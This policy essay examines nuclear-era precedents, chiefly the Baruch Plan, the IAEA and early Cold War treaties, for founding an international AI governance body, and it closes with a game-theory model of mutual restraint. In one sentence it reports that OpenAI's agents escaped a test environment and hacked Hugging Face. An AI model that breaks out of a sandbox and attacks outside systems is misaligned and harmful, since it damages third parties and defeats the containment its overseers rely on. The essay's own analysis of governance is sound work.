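# Nuclear-era precedents for an international AI governance body

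## The question and the nuclear record behind it

An international AI governance body would be a standing organisation with members, staff and agreed powers to oversee the most capable AI models across borders. No such body exists. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) points out that no multilateral organisation has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. Many proposals for a governance body use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The question is whether rival states, and the companies that build the models, can create an effective body now, and whether waiting would make it harder.

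The nuclear comparison entered public debate in 2023. OpenAI said that a body like the IAEA could restrict model deployment, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, liked the idea but said that only member states could create such an agency, according to TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that by May 2026 OpenAI was backing a global body led by the United States with China as a member.

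Governments took up the idea on 21 September 2026, when the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the President of the Republic of Finland's website. The 22 leaders and ministers who signed at the launch asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The text does not mention the IAEA, but the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made that comparison separately, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call is not binding. It does not create an agency or set thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. A day after the launch, the United States, China,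 Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports.

The main argument for acting quickly is that early arrangements become entrenched. Accascina argues that AI companies and the governments that host them are now settling the rules between themselves, and that every later decision will tend to extend those arrangements because extending them is easier than replacing them. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argues that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and proposes that a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies begin the work.

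The Collingridge dilemma, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, weighs against this. People can easily change a technology's design while it is new, but by the time they can see its effects, change is difficult. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds the dilemma in the history of the internet and takes no position on whether stronger government control at the start would have worked better. Acting early is therefore risky too, because the founders may write rules for the wrong danger.

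### Bodies, treaties and checks

People often use "an agreement on AI" to mean several different things, which the nuclear record helps to separate. The IAEA is a governance body with members, inspectors and a budget, and it keeps working between crises. A treaty is a binding agreement between states and need not create an organisation. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, for example, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but no organisation runs it. A dialogue is looser than a treaty. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that the UN's first AI dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, seated all 193 member states with companies and researchers. The dialogue gave nobody the power to inspect anything.

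A confidence-building measure makes rivals' conduct easier to interpret without limiting their capabilities. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, without giving up any missiles. States can often take such steps without waiting for a comprehensive treaty, so the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends that governments extend hotlines and notification arrangements to AI incidents now.

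Verification means collecting and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping its commitments. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Neither side at those gates had to think well of the other. Trust means expecting a rival to behave well, while reliance on checks means being willing to proceed because bad behaviour would probably be discovered in time. Verification lets rivals replace a good deal of trust with reliance on checks, but not all of it, because an inspector or a technical partner sees things that the host would prefer to keep private. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a study by Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, in which sharing the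 more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information.

The worry about delay is that competition will harden as each side builds forces, industries and domestic interests that make restraint difficult to accept. Evidence of this could include the forces or systems already in use, the money and jobs that depend on continued growth, and how governments respond to proposed limits, in particular whether they reject terms they once favoured or demand wider exemptions each time. Spending data is the easiest to find. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a February 2026 roundtable compared the Manhattan Project, at under $50 billion, with current investment in AI data centres of more than $400 billion. That comparison shows how large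 an industry now has a stake in continuing. It is weaker evidence that governments would refuse restraint, and there are some signs that they might accept it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (2026) reported that on 20 September 2026 senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety despite fierce competition.

### From Bohr's appeal to the end of the Cold War

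| Year | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | The physicist Niels Bohr urges Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy | Proposal |
| 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb and drops two on Japan | Weapon |
| 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control to the UN | Proposal |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | Weapon |
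| 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes "Atoms for Peace" | Proposal |
| 1957 | The IAEA begins work | Governance body |
| 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis | Crisis |
| 1963 | Washington and Moscow set up a hotline | Crisis communication channel |
| 1963 | Both sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain | Treaty |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | Treaty |
| 1972 | The SALT I agreements set the first limits on the two sides' strategic missiles | Treaty and interim agreement |
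| 1987 | The INF Treaty abolishes the two sides' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Treaty |
| 1988 | The two sides agree to announce missile launches in advance | Confidence-building measure |
| 1991 | The START treaty requires deep cuts in strategic weapons; the Soviet Union dissolves | Treaty |

Most of the agreements in this list came well after the rivalry had begun. The IAEA began work eight years after the first Soviet test, and the superpowers accepted no limit on their own long-range missiles until 1972. These dates are evidence against the view that a body must come early or not at all, but they don't settle whether an earlier one would have achieved more.

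People treat the nuclear record as a model because some of its results are good. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer notes that only ten have ever built them, and that one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Vermeer also writes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, even as it produced important parts of the system that later contained that spread.

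The rivals in AI are a more mixed group. Companies, mainly American and Chinese, build the most capable models of late 2026. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. A state programme can also be a frontier developer, but private money pays for most of the work. Some of these companies already sign texts alongside governments. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a declaration on 9 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The published list of signatories did not include the American or Chinese government, Google, or any Chinese developer.

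### The argument for acting now

The case for founding a body soon rests on six premises:

1. Early action is easier, because rivals accept limits more readily before competition hardens.
2. The rivals share an interest in restraint: each prefers some limits to unrestrained competition, judged by its own aims.
3. They can communicate and negotiate fast enough to keep up with the technology.
4. Others can check the promises, and would probably detect a breach in time to respond.
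5. Governments can give a body real authority.
6. Governments, or the body itself, can bind companies as well as states.

Only the claim that early action is easier gives a reason to hurry. The other five claims concern whether an effective body is possible at all. If rivals could build one just as well in ten years as now, there is no special reason to rush. If delay does make the task harder but nobody can yet check whether rivals are keeping their promises, acting quickly would create a body that cannot tell who is cheating.

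The premises are also in tension with one another. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, hold that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of weapons. If that is right, the shared interest took years of rivalry to form, and the best moment for an agreement was not the earliest one. Inspection methods also take time to develop, so a negotiator in a hurry may have to limit an agreement to what existing methods can check or accept promises that nobody can verify.

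### How far an analogy can carry it

Several of these premises are claims about what is possible, which a single good case can help establish. The presence of inspectors at Votkinsk shows that hostile governments sometimes accept intrusive checks. Applying this to AI also requires an argument that whatever made the checks work (large missiles, few factories) has a counterpart among chips, data centres and software. The premise that early action is easier is harder to support because it is a comparison. Supporting it requires knowing both what happened when people acted early and what would have happened if the same people had waited, and the historical record covers only one of these.

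Hatz's review is the best guide to how researchers have used the analogy. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence", then checked the reference lists for more. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with an actual nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI. That left 43 studies on four subjects: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

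Hatz's main finding is that researchers use the analogy for purposes that do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. They borrow terms such as deterrence and stability to describe strategic competition. They draw warnings from what failed, or from what worked for reasons that do not apply to AI. They also use the analogy to make radical proposals respectable. If statesmen once seriously discussed an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities, then an international monopoly over key AI resources can at least be discussed.

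This is a fair defence of studying the nuclear record but a weaker defence of copying it, because a proposal can be discussable without being feasible. The selection also somewhat favours the analogy, since the search looked for studies that draw nuclear lessons, and someone who thought the comparison worthless would seldom write one. Even so, most of the analyses that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, citing the agency's own trouble with enforcement, the greater difficulty of monitoring software than uranium, and the speed of AI development. The experts at the February 2026 roundtable similarly found the analogy "informative and incomplete" and doubted that a model based on the IAEA would transfer.

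Vermeer widens the comparison to four technologies and asks which features shaped their governance: security or safety risks, both civilian and military uses, high barriers to entry, and physical assets that someone can control. Only nuclear technology has all four. The early internet posed no overt security risk, and governments could leave much of its governance to engineers. Encryption posed risks but had no physical assets to control. American export controls on it largely collapsed within a few years of a 1996 report that criticized them, after doing some damage to the American software industry. Genetic engineering had low barriers to entry, yet in the 1970s a small community of scientists who agreed about the dangers kept a voluntary moratorium. That consensus later weakened, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes.

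On this view, the right precedent depends on what AI turns out to be. If it poses grave risks, takes vast resources and depends on hardware that outsiders can monitor, Vermeer thinks something like an IAEA might help. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, encryption is the precedent to worry about. AI currently has features of both, because its data centres are enormous and visible but a finished model is a file that people can copy. Vermeer also thought in 2024 that AI catastrophe remained too vague to support the kind of consensus that formed around nuclear war, and that a serious incident might change this. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times, OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The September call cites events of this kind, but the industry remains divided over whether to slow down.

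Some of the trouble with analogies comes from the history itself. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich rejects as too simple the story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people who shaped the early nuclear order believed they could not stop the spread, and building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the war. States adopted the controls they were willing to agree on, which were not the most watertight ones available.

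There are also fewer independent cases than there appear to be. Hatz relays a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe that the nuclear age is a sample of one, and that warning applies to the table above. Its dozen entries are far from independent, because the treaties and channels come mostly from the same two governments and each made the next easier or harder. Ord, another author in the review, adds that history offers no direct counterfactuals. For example, we cannot test how 1946 would have gone with a different Soviet leader.

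Successful agreements also attract more attention than failed ones. The IAEA still exists and had 176 member states by 2023, so people who want an AI body start with it. Far fewer start with the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which governments set up in early 1946, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, to negotiate international control of atomic energy. It reached no agreement, and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

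## Acting before an arms race begins

Governments set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission less than six months after Hiroshima, and it is the closest nuclear-era test of early action. Its failure is evidence against the claim that early limits are easier. How strong that evidence is depends on why the talks failed and whether 1946 was really early.

### Moving first or waiting

The case for acting before an arms race begins is that a new technology is easier to limit. Few parties have it, so few have to agree. They have spent little on it, so a limit wastes little of their investment. The companies, laboratories and military branches that would later lobby against a limit are still small. Nobody has a lead to protect, and parties who cannot tell which of them will come out ahead may accept rules that would bind the winner. The American consultants Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946)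 drafted the first detailed plan for atomic control, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They thought the race had already started and wanted a workable plan before it gained too much momentum to stop.

There were few atomic powers in 1946, and the arsenal was tiny. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. It notes that an American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. But the Manhattan Project had already cost a great deal, and the armed services were competing over the new weapon. There was also no doubt about who was ahead. The United States had a monopoly, so it had the most to give up, and the Soviet Union had the most to gain by catching up. Negotiators would have had to meet several years earlier to find the two sides uncertain of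 their ranking, but the bomb project was secret then, and diplomats did not know that there was anything to discuss.

AI in late 2026 is early in some of these respects and late in others. Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out in 2021 that AI was already a major economic technology used around the world, whereas in the 1940s the commercial value of atomic energy was unclear and the industry occupied only a few sites. AI therefore has far more money and vested interests behind it than atomic energy had when Baruch spoke.

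The case for waiting rests on Collingridge's point about early ignorance, and the plans of 1946 support it. Barnard and colleagues placed some of their hopes in "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another isotope (a variant of the same element) so that it would still produce power but not readily explode. They admitted that a capable state could reverse the process with a large enough plant, and denaturing never worked as they had hoped. Other scientists attacked the idea almost at once. Manhattan Project scientists held a conference to review it within two weeks of publication, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

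The plan also assumed that uranium was scarce enough for one agency to control. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, and owning every mine was no longer practical. The consultants also saw no prospect of nuclear fusion on Earth, yet the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need a fission bomb to set them off. But a single hidden weapon would have mattered far more.

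Governments were just as unsure of their own interests. They had not settled what the bomb was for, so they could hardly judge what they would lose by renouncing it. In the United States, army planners thought of it as a way to slow Soviet armies, while the air force came to see it as a knockout blow.

One way to reduce the risk of writing rules for the wrong danger is to found a body that can change its own rules. Barnard and colleagues wanted an agency with its own research staff that could move the line between safe and dangerous work as knowledge grew. This greatly reduces the risk, but it makes joining a bigger commitment. A state that joins accepts rules that nobody has written yet, and it has to trust whoever will write them.

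### From Bohr's memorandum to the UN commission

Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb project and to open talks on international control before the weapon existed. In his memorandum of July 1944, he warned of an arms race and called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain in it how anyone would check compliance, who would control the raw materials or what would happen to the existing plants. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, his main effect was to make the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

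In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, made a similar case from inside the government. They told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years, and they suggested publishing the science and letting an international organisation carry out inspections. In December 1944 Stimson wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its domestic rule in exchange for atomic information, but by September 1945 he had dropped that condition. He now proposed a simple covenant under which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, and the West would share peaceful applications and agree not to use the bomb. Some who heard him present the idea to the Cabinet thought he wanted to give Moscow the bomb.

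Serious planning began only after the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb to the public. In early November 1945 Bush drew up the first staged plan. Countries would first exchange basic science, then admit UN inspectors and gradually share industrial knowledge. In the final stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Later that month the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons and called for a UN commission. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a version of Bush's plan after finding that the bomb did not make Soviet diplomats more willing to compromise. He took it to Moscow in December, where the Soviet government agreed to a commission. The UN General Assembly established the commission on 24 January 1946.

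### An authority that would own the dangerous work

Byrnes also appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to prepare the American position. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer was their leading physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They worked from 23 January to 16 March and produced what is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

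The consultants began, as most people did, with the idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, but they gave it up. A factory that makes fuel for power stations does much the same work as one that makes explosive for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. The consultants estimated that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Every visit would imply that the host was lying. The job would not attract good scientists, and the mediocre ones who took it would not recognise a new process designed to deceive them.

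Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the reactors and separation plants that could produce material for bombs. It would take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that nobody else could get ahead of it. Governments and private laboratories could run small research reactors and, later, power stations under licence, using denatured fuel that the authority would still own.

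Ownership by the authority would make violations much easier to detect. If only the authority may lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. The chapter of the report reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that inspectors can find an operation that should not exist far more easily than the misuse of a lawful one. A secret programme would also have to go undetected at every stage from mine to bomb.

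The consultants did not expect the authority to defend its plants against a host country, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations. If one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would warn the rest of the world, and any arms race would start on roughly even terms. This security was modest, but more believable than a promise of permanent peace.

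The plan's weak point was the transition. Barnard and colleagues held that the authority had to control raw materials first, because nothing else would work without that. They did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, and the committee's covering letter stressed that the plan did not require it to stop at the outset. American plants would stay on American soil throughout, so the United States would keep its advantage if the plan collapsed partway through. The consultants left the rest of the timetable to diplomats, reasoning that it affected whether states would accept the plan, not whether the plan would work. That distinction was too simple, because the timetable determined which side would be exposed and for how many years, and the negotiations soon came to depend on it.

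### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and rewrote parts of it. He kept the proposed international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His largest changes concerned punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain penalties for violators and insisted that no state should be able to veto them, as any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could under the UN Charter. He argued that once the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within a year, which left no time for long debate.

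The argument has some force when the violator is a small state but very little when it is a great power, because the only real sanction against the Soviet Union or the United States was war, and a UN veto could not stop other states from going to war. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all criticised Baruch's stand on the veto. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic" even as they applauded the speech. Baruch nevertheless made the clause the centre of his case to the American public, so he could hardly drop it later.

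Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would destroy their stocks within three months and, within six, pass laws against violations, and the veto would stay. Two committees would handle the exchange of information and the prevention of harmful uses. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that in late July Gromyko added that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but dismissed the American emphasis on inspection as greatly exaggerated.

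| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous work | An international authority, from the mine onwards | An international authority, with more mining and refining in private hands | Each state, under a ban on weapons |
| First step | Authority gains control of raw materials | Survey of uranium and thorium | Ban on atomic weapons |
| End of the American bombs | Some later stage, with no date | After the control system is working | Within three months |
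| Punishment | Left largely open | Swift penalties with no veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |

Each side proposed starting with a step that was dangerous for the other. Under Gromyko's draft, the United States would destroy all its atomic weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. American troops were leaving Europe while a large Soviet army remained, so American officials saw the bomb as their counterweight. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would start by revealing its uranium deposits while American factories kept making bombs. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

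The Soviet Union also had more to lose if the plan broke down after the survey. The United States would still have its bombs, but the Soviet Union could not take back the locations of its mines, which would help anyone planning an air attack on the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe call this imbalance a hidden American veto, since the United States could withdraw after the early stages having given up very little. A fairer schedule might have matched each Soviet disclosure with an American step of similar weight, such as a pause in production. But the two governments would have had to agree on what counted as similar, and neither knew how strong the other was.

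### The vote of December 1946 and the Soviet bomb

Soviet cables show some movement on inspection in the six months after Baruch's speech, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* concludes that neither side budged. Neither side did budge on the veto over punishment. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection. In November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin for permission to propose special inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed. The historian David Holloway, who describes these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, warns against reading them as a sign that Moscow was seeking agreement. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its atomic monopoly,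 and a counterproposal that looked reasonable helped him do that.

Baruch forced a decision in December. The text he proposed, which Gromyko (1946) sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, asked the permanent members to promise not to use their veto to shield a violator. It also let the commission decide when each stage of the transition was complete. Most members sided with the United States, and on 30 December the commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), who covered the session for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the veto over punishments the only major point of divergence in *1946*. Gromyko had conceded that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority.

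The two sides were further apart than they looked to a reporter in the room, because the commission could only recommend a plan and the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history, dates the plan's failure to early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. In mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself went to Baruch's successor to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks. Both countries had continued their weapons programmes without interruption. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. The two countries' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

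### Why control failed

The best-documented cause is Stalin's determination to have the bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have stopped building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American ones. This is a late recollection, but it fits the date of the crash programme, and it is hard to think of a 1946 treaty text that would have changed Stalin's mind.

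American insincerity also explains a good deal, though some Americans were more sincere than others. The consultants believed in their plan. Truman had some interest in early 1946 but lost it by the middle of the year, as he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet policy. Baruch and his advisers thought that their offer was the most the United States could safely make. They preferred having no agreement and keeping an American lead, which they expected to last for decades, to accepting a softer agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian, Shane Maddock, who sees the whole plan as propaganda, but the evidence does not require that conclusion, since a negotiator can make a sincere offer and still be content for the other side to refuse it.

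Much of that contentment came from secrecy. From late 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which critics of his estimate could not question because they did not know about it. Truman believed him, and with a rival twenty years away there was little reason to make painful concessions. Bush and Conant's estimate of four years was much closer to the truth. Secrecy therefore weakened the strongest argument for acting early by hiding from the people in charge how little time they had.

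Muddled American policymaking made matters worse. Byrnes left powerful members of Congress out of his diplomacy in 1945, and they undermined it. Truman then passed over officials who knew the subject and appointed Baruch, largely to satisfy Congress. He soon regretted the choice. The scientists who might have improved the American plan spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home.

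Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough causes that removing one would not have changed the outcome. They think better-informed and better-organised policy would probably not have produced an agreement. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, rough military parity, or leaders far more worried about the distant future. Barton Bernstein had similarly concluded in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks that the other demanded as a condition of agreement.

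Others give more weight to individual leaders and their decisions. Oppenheimer, writing in 1948, accepted that Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation but thought his own government should have gone directly to the Soviet leadership instead of working through UN forums with little diplomatic power. Summerscales emphasizes Baruch's revisions to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, saying that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the report but rejected the Baruch Plan at once. The historian Martin Sherwin argued that Roosevelt's wartime decision to keep the atomic bomb project from Stalin narrowed the choices Truman inherited. Another historian, Vladislav Zubok, has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

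Some of these objections are stronger than others. Dropping Baruch's revisions would have removed one source of friction, but the original plan also put foreign officials in charge of Soviet uranium at the start and left the American bombs until late. Direct talks would still have been with Stalin. Zubok's suggestion is more awkward for Zaidi and Dafoe because it makes the outcome depend on one man's health. They warn that a single large shock could have changed the course of events, which is hard to reconcile with the word "overdetermined". They also say that the causes were interrelated. If Stalin's refusal fed American distrust, and American distrust made the bomb more attractive to Stalin, a change in one would have weakened the other.

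Their judgement is therefore convincing for the negotiations that took place between June and December 1946, but less so for 1944, when nobody tried what Bohr recommended. His approach would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, and it would have spared Stalin from learning about the bomb as a finished weapon in someone else's hands. There is no evidence that Stalin would have responded by giving up a bomb of his own. The most one can say for Bohr's proposal is that, unlike Baruch's, it was never shown to fail.

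During the American monopoly, several American generals also favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that it accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. The United States lacked both the public support and the means to carry out such proposals, with 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and a poor idea of where the targets were. But they illustrate a danger of early bargaining between unequal rivals, which is that the leader may conclude it can impose control, and the follower, expecting this, has another reason to hide what it is doing.

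The attempt was still worth making, even if the chance of success was small, because the talks did not slow the American programme and success would have prevented an enormous build-up. Negotiating was also much less risky than signing a bad treaty would have been.

### Three early treaties that held

The Cold War also produced early agreements that lasted. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bars them from fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone of 12 nautical miles. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in any of these places since.

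All three came before anyone had deployed the weapons in question, which is what advocates of early action recommend. They also required the signatories to give up only options they did not much want, and let them keep weapons that did the same job. The Outer Space Treaty does not ban long-range missiles, although their warheads travel through space, and it permits the spy satellites on which both superpowers already relied. The Seabed Treaty does not restrict submarines, which are better places for missiles than the sea floor because they can move.

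The Antarctic case is more complicated because seven states had already claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British personnel landing at Hope Bay. The Antarctic Treaty left existing claims as they were. No state had to renounce its claim, but none could make a new one while the treaty was in force. The treaty also gave the main parties the right to inspect any station at any time, and American observers used this right to visit Soviet stations in 1964. The Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors on its own territory, but it could accept them in Antarctica, where its stations had weather instruments and no weapons factories.

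The 1946 negotiations failed where these treaties succeeded because they demanded a larger sacrifice. Each side asked the other to give up, or never build, the weapon the other thought most important to its security. Rivalry cannot explain the difference, since the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in both periods. Timing cannot explain it either, since the Baruch Plan came earlier in the nuclear arms race than the Outer Space Treaty did in the development of satellites. Agreements that demand large sacrifices can also come late in an arms race, as the missile treaties of 1972 and 1987 show.

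Governments often give up little by accepting a ban because nobody has built the weapon yet, so timing still helps explain why they agree. Once a government has orbital weapons, it also has a command to run them, contractors to supply them and war plans that include them. The Soviet Union came close to this. In the late 1960s it tested a missile that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth, and the United States decided that a partial orbit did not break the treaty. The system stayed small, and the Soviet Union later retired it. Without the ban, there might have been stronger pressure to build a weapon that stayed in orbit. But the treaty may have prevented very little, because ordinary missiles were cheaper and more accurate.

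These agreements are also better precedents for treaties than for governance bodies. None of them created an international authority to govern the area it covered. The Antarctic parties met regularly but had no permanent secretariat until 2004, and the space and seabed treaties rely on states to check compliance through their own observations. A similar AI agreement would ban something no government or company depends on yet, such as letting an AI model decide to launch nuclear weapons. Under a limit on training the most capable models, companies that have already bought the chips and governments that expect to need the results would have to give up far more. In that respect, the limit would resemble the bargain proposed in 1946.

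## Shared interest between rivals

A government may accept a burdensome limit if the same limit binds its rival and the government values the rival's restraint more than its own freedom. When this is true of both rivals, they share an interest in restraint, even if their reasons differ.

Rivals can share an interest without sharing values. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion and elections, yet they drafted a treaty together in the 1960s. Shared fear is closer to shared interest, but two governments can dread the same disaster while each would rather risk it than let the other get ahead. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that cooperation failed in 1946 partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat that called for it. Public statements of concern are even weaker evidence of shared interest, because a government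 can make them without giving anything up.

### A two-player example

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers measure how much each side values the result, with A's value listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rivals A and B share an interest in mutual restraint, which gives each a payoff of 3, compared with 1 if both race. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, racing gives A 4 instead of 3, and if B races, it gives A 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

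Now suppose that any racing, by one side or both, carries a probability q of a disaster that costs each side 10. The average cost of that risk is 10q, and A's results become:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | −10q |
| A races | 4 − 10q | 1 − 10q |

If B restrains, A does better to restrain too when 3 > 4 − 10q, or when q is above 0.1. If B races, A does better by exactly 1 if it also races, however large q is, because B has already exposed both sides to the disaster and A would fall behind by restraining without making anyone safer. A risk above one in ten therefore makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual racing remains stable as well.

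Both sides must also believe the risk is that high. If A puts q at 0.2 and B puts it at 0.05, B expects 3.5 from racing alone and only 3 from restraint. B will race, so A will too, however worried A is.

Even if both believe it, each must also expect the other to act on it. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p − 10q(1 − p) from restraint and 1 + 3p − 10q from racing, so restraint is better only when p is above 0.1/q. That threshold is 50 per cent at q = 0.2 and about 91 per cent at q = 0.11.

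These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a second racer added more than 0.1 to the probability of disaster, A would do better to show restraint even against a racing rival. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the risk would have to exceed 0.7 before either side would match the other's restraint. And a leader who expected to win an open race might value it at more than 3, in which case mutual restraint would be a shared interest only if the risk of disaster brought the race's expected value below 3.

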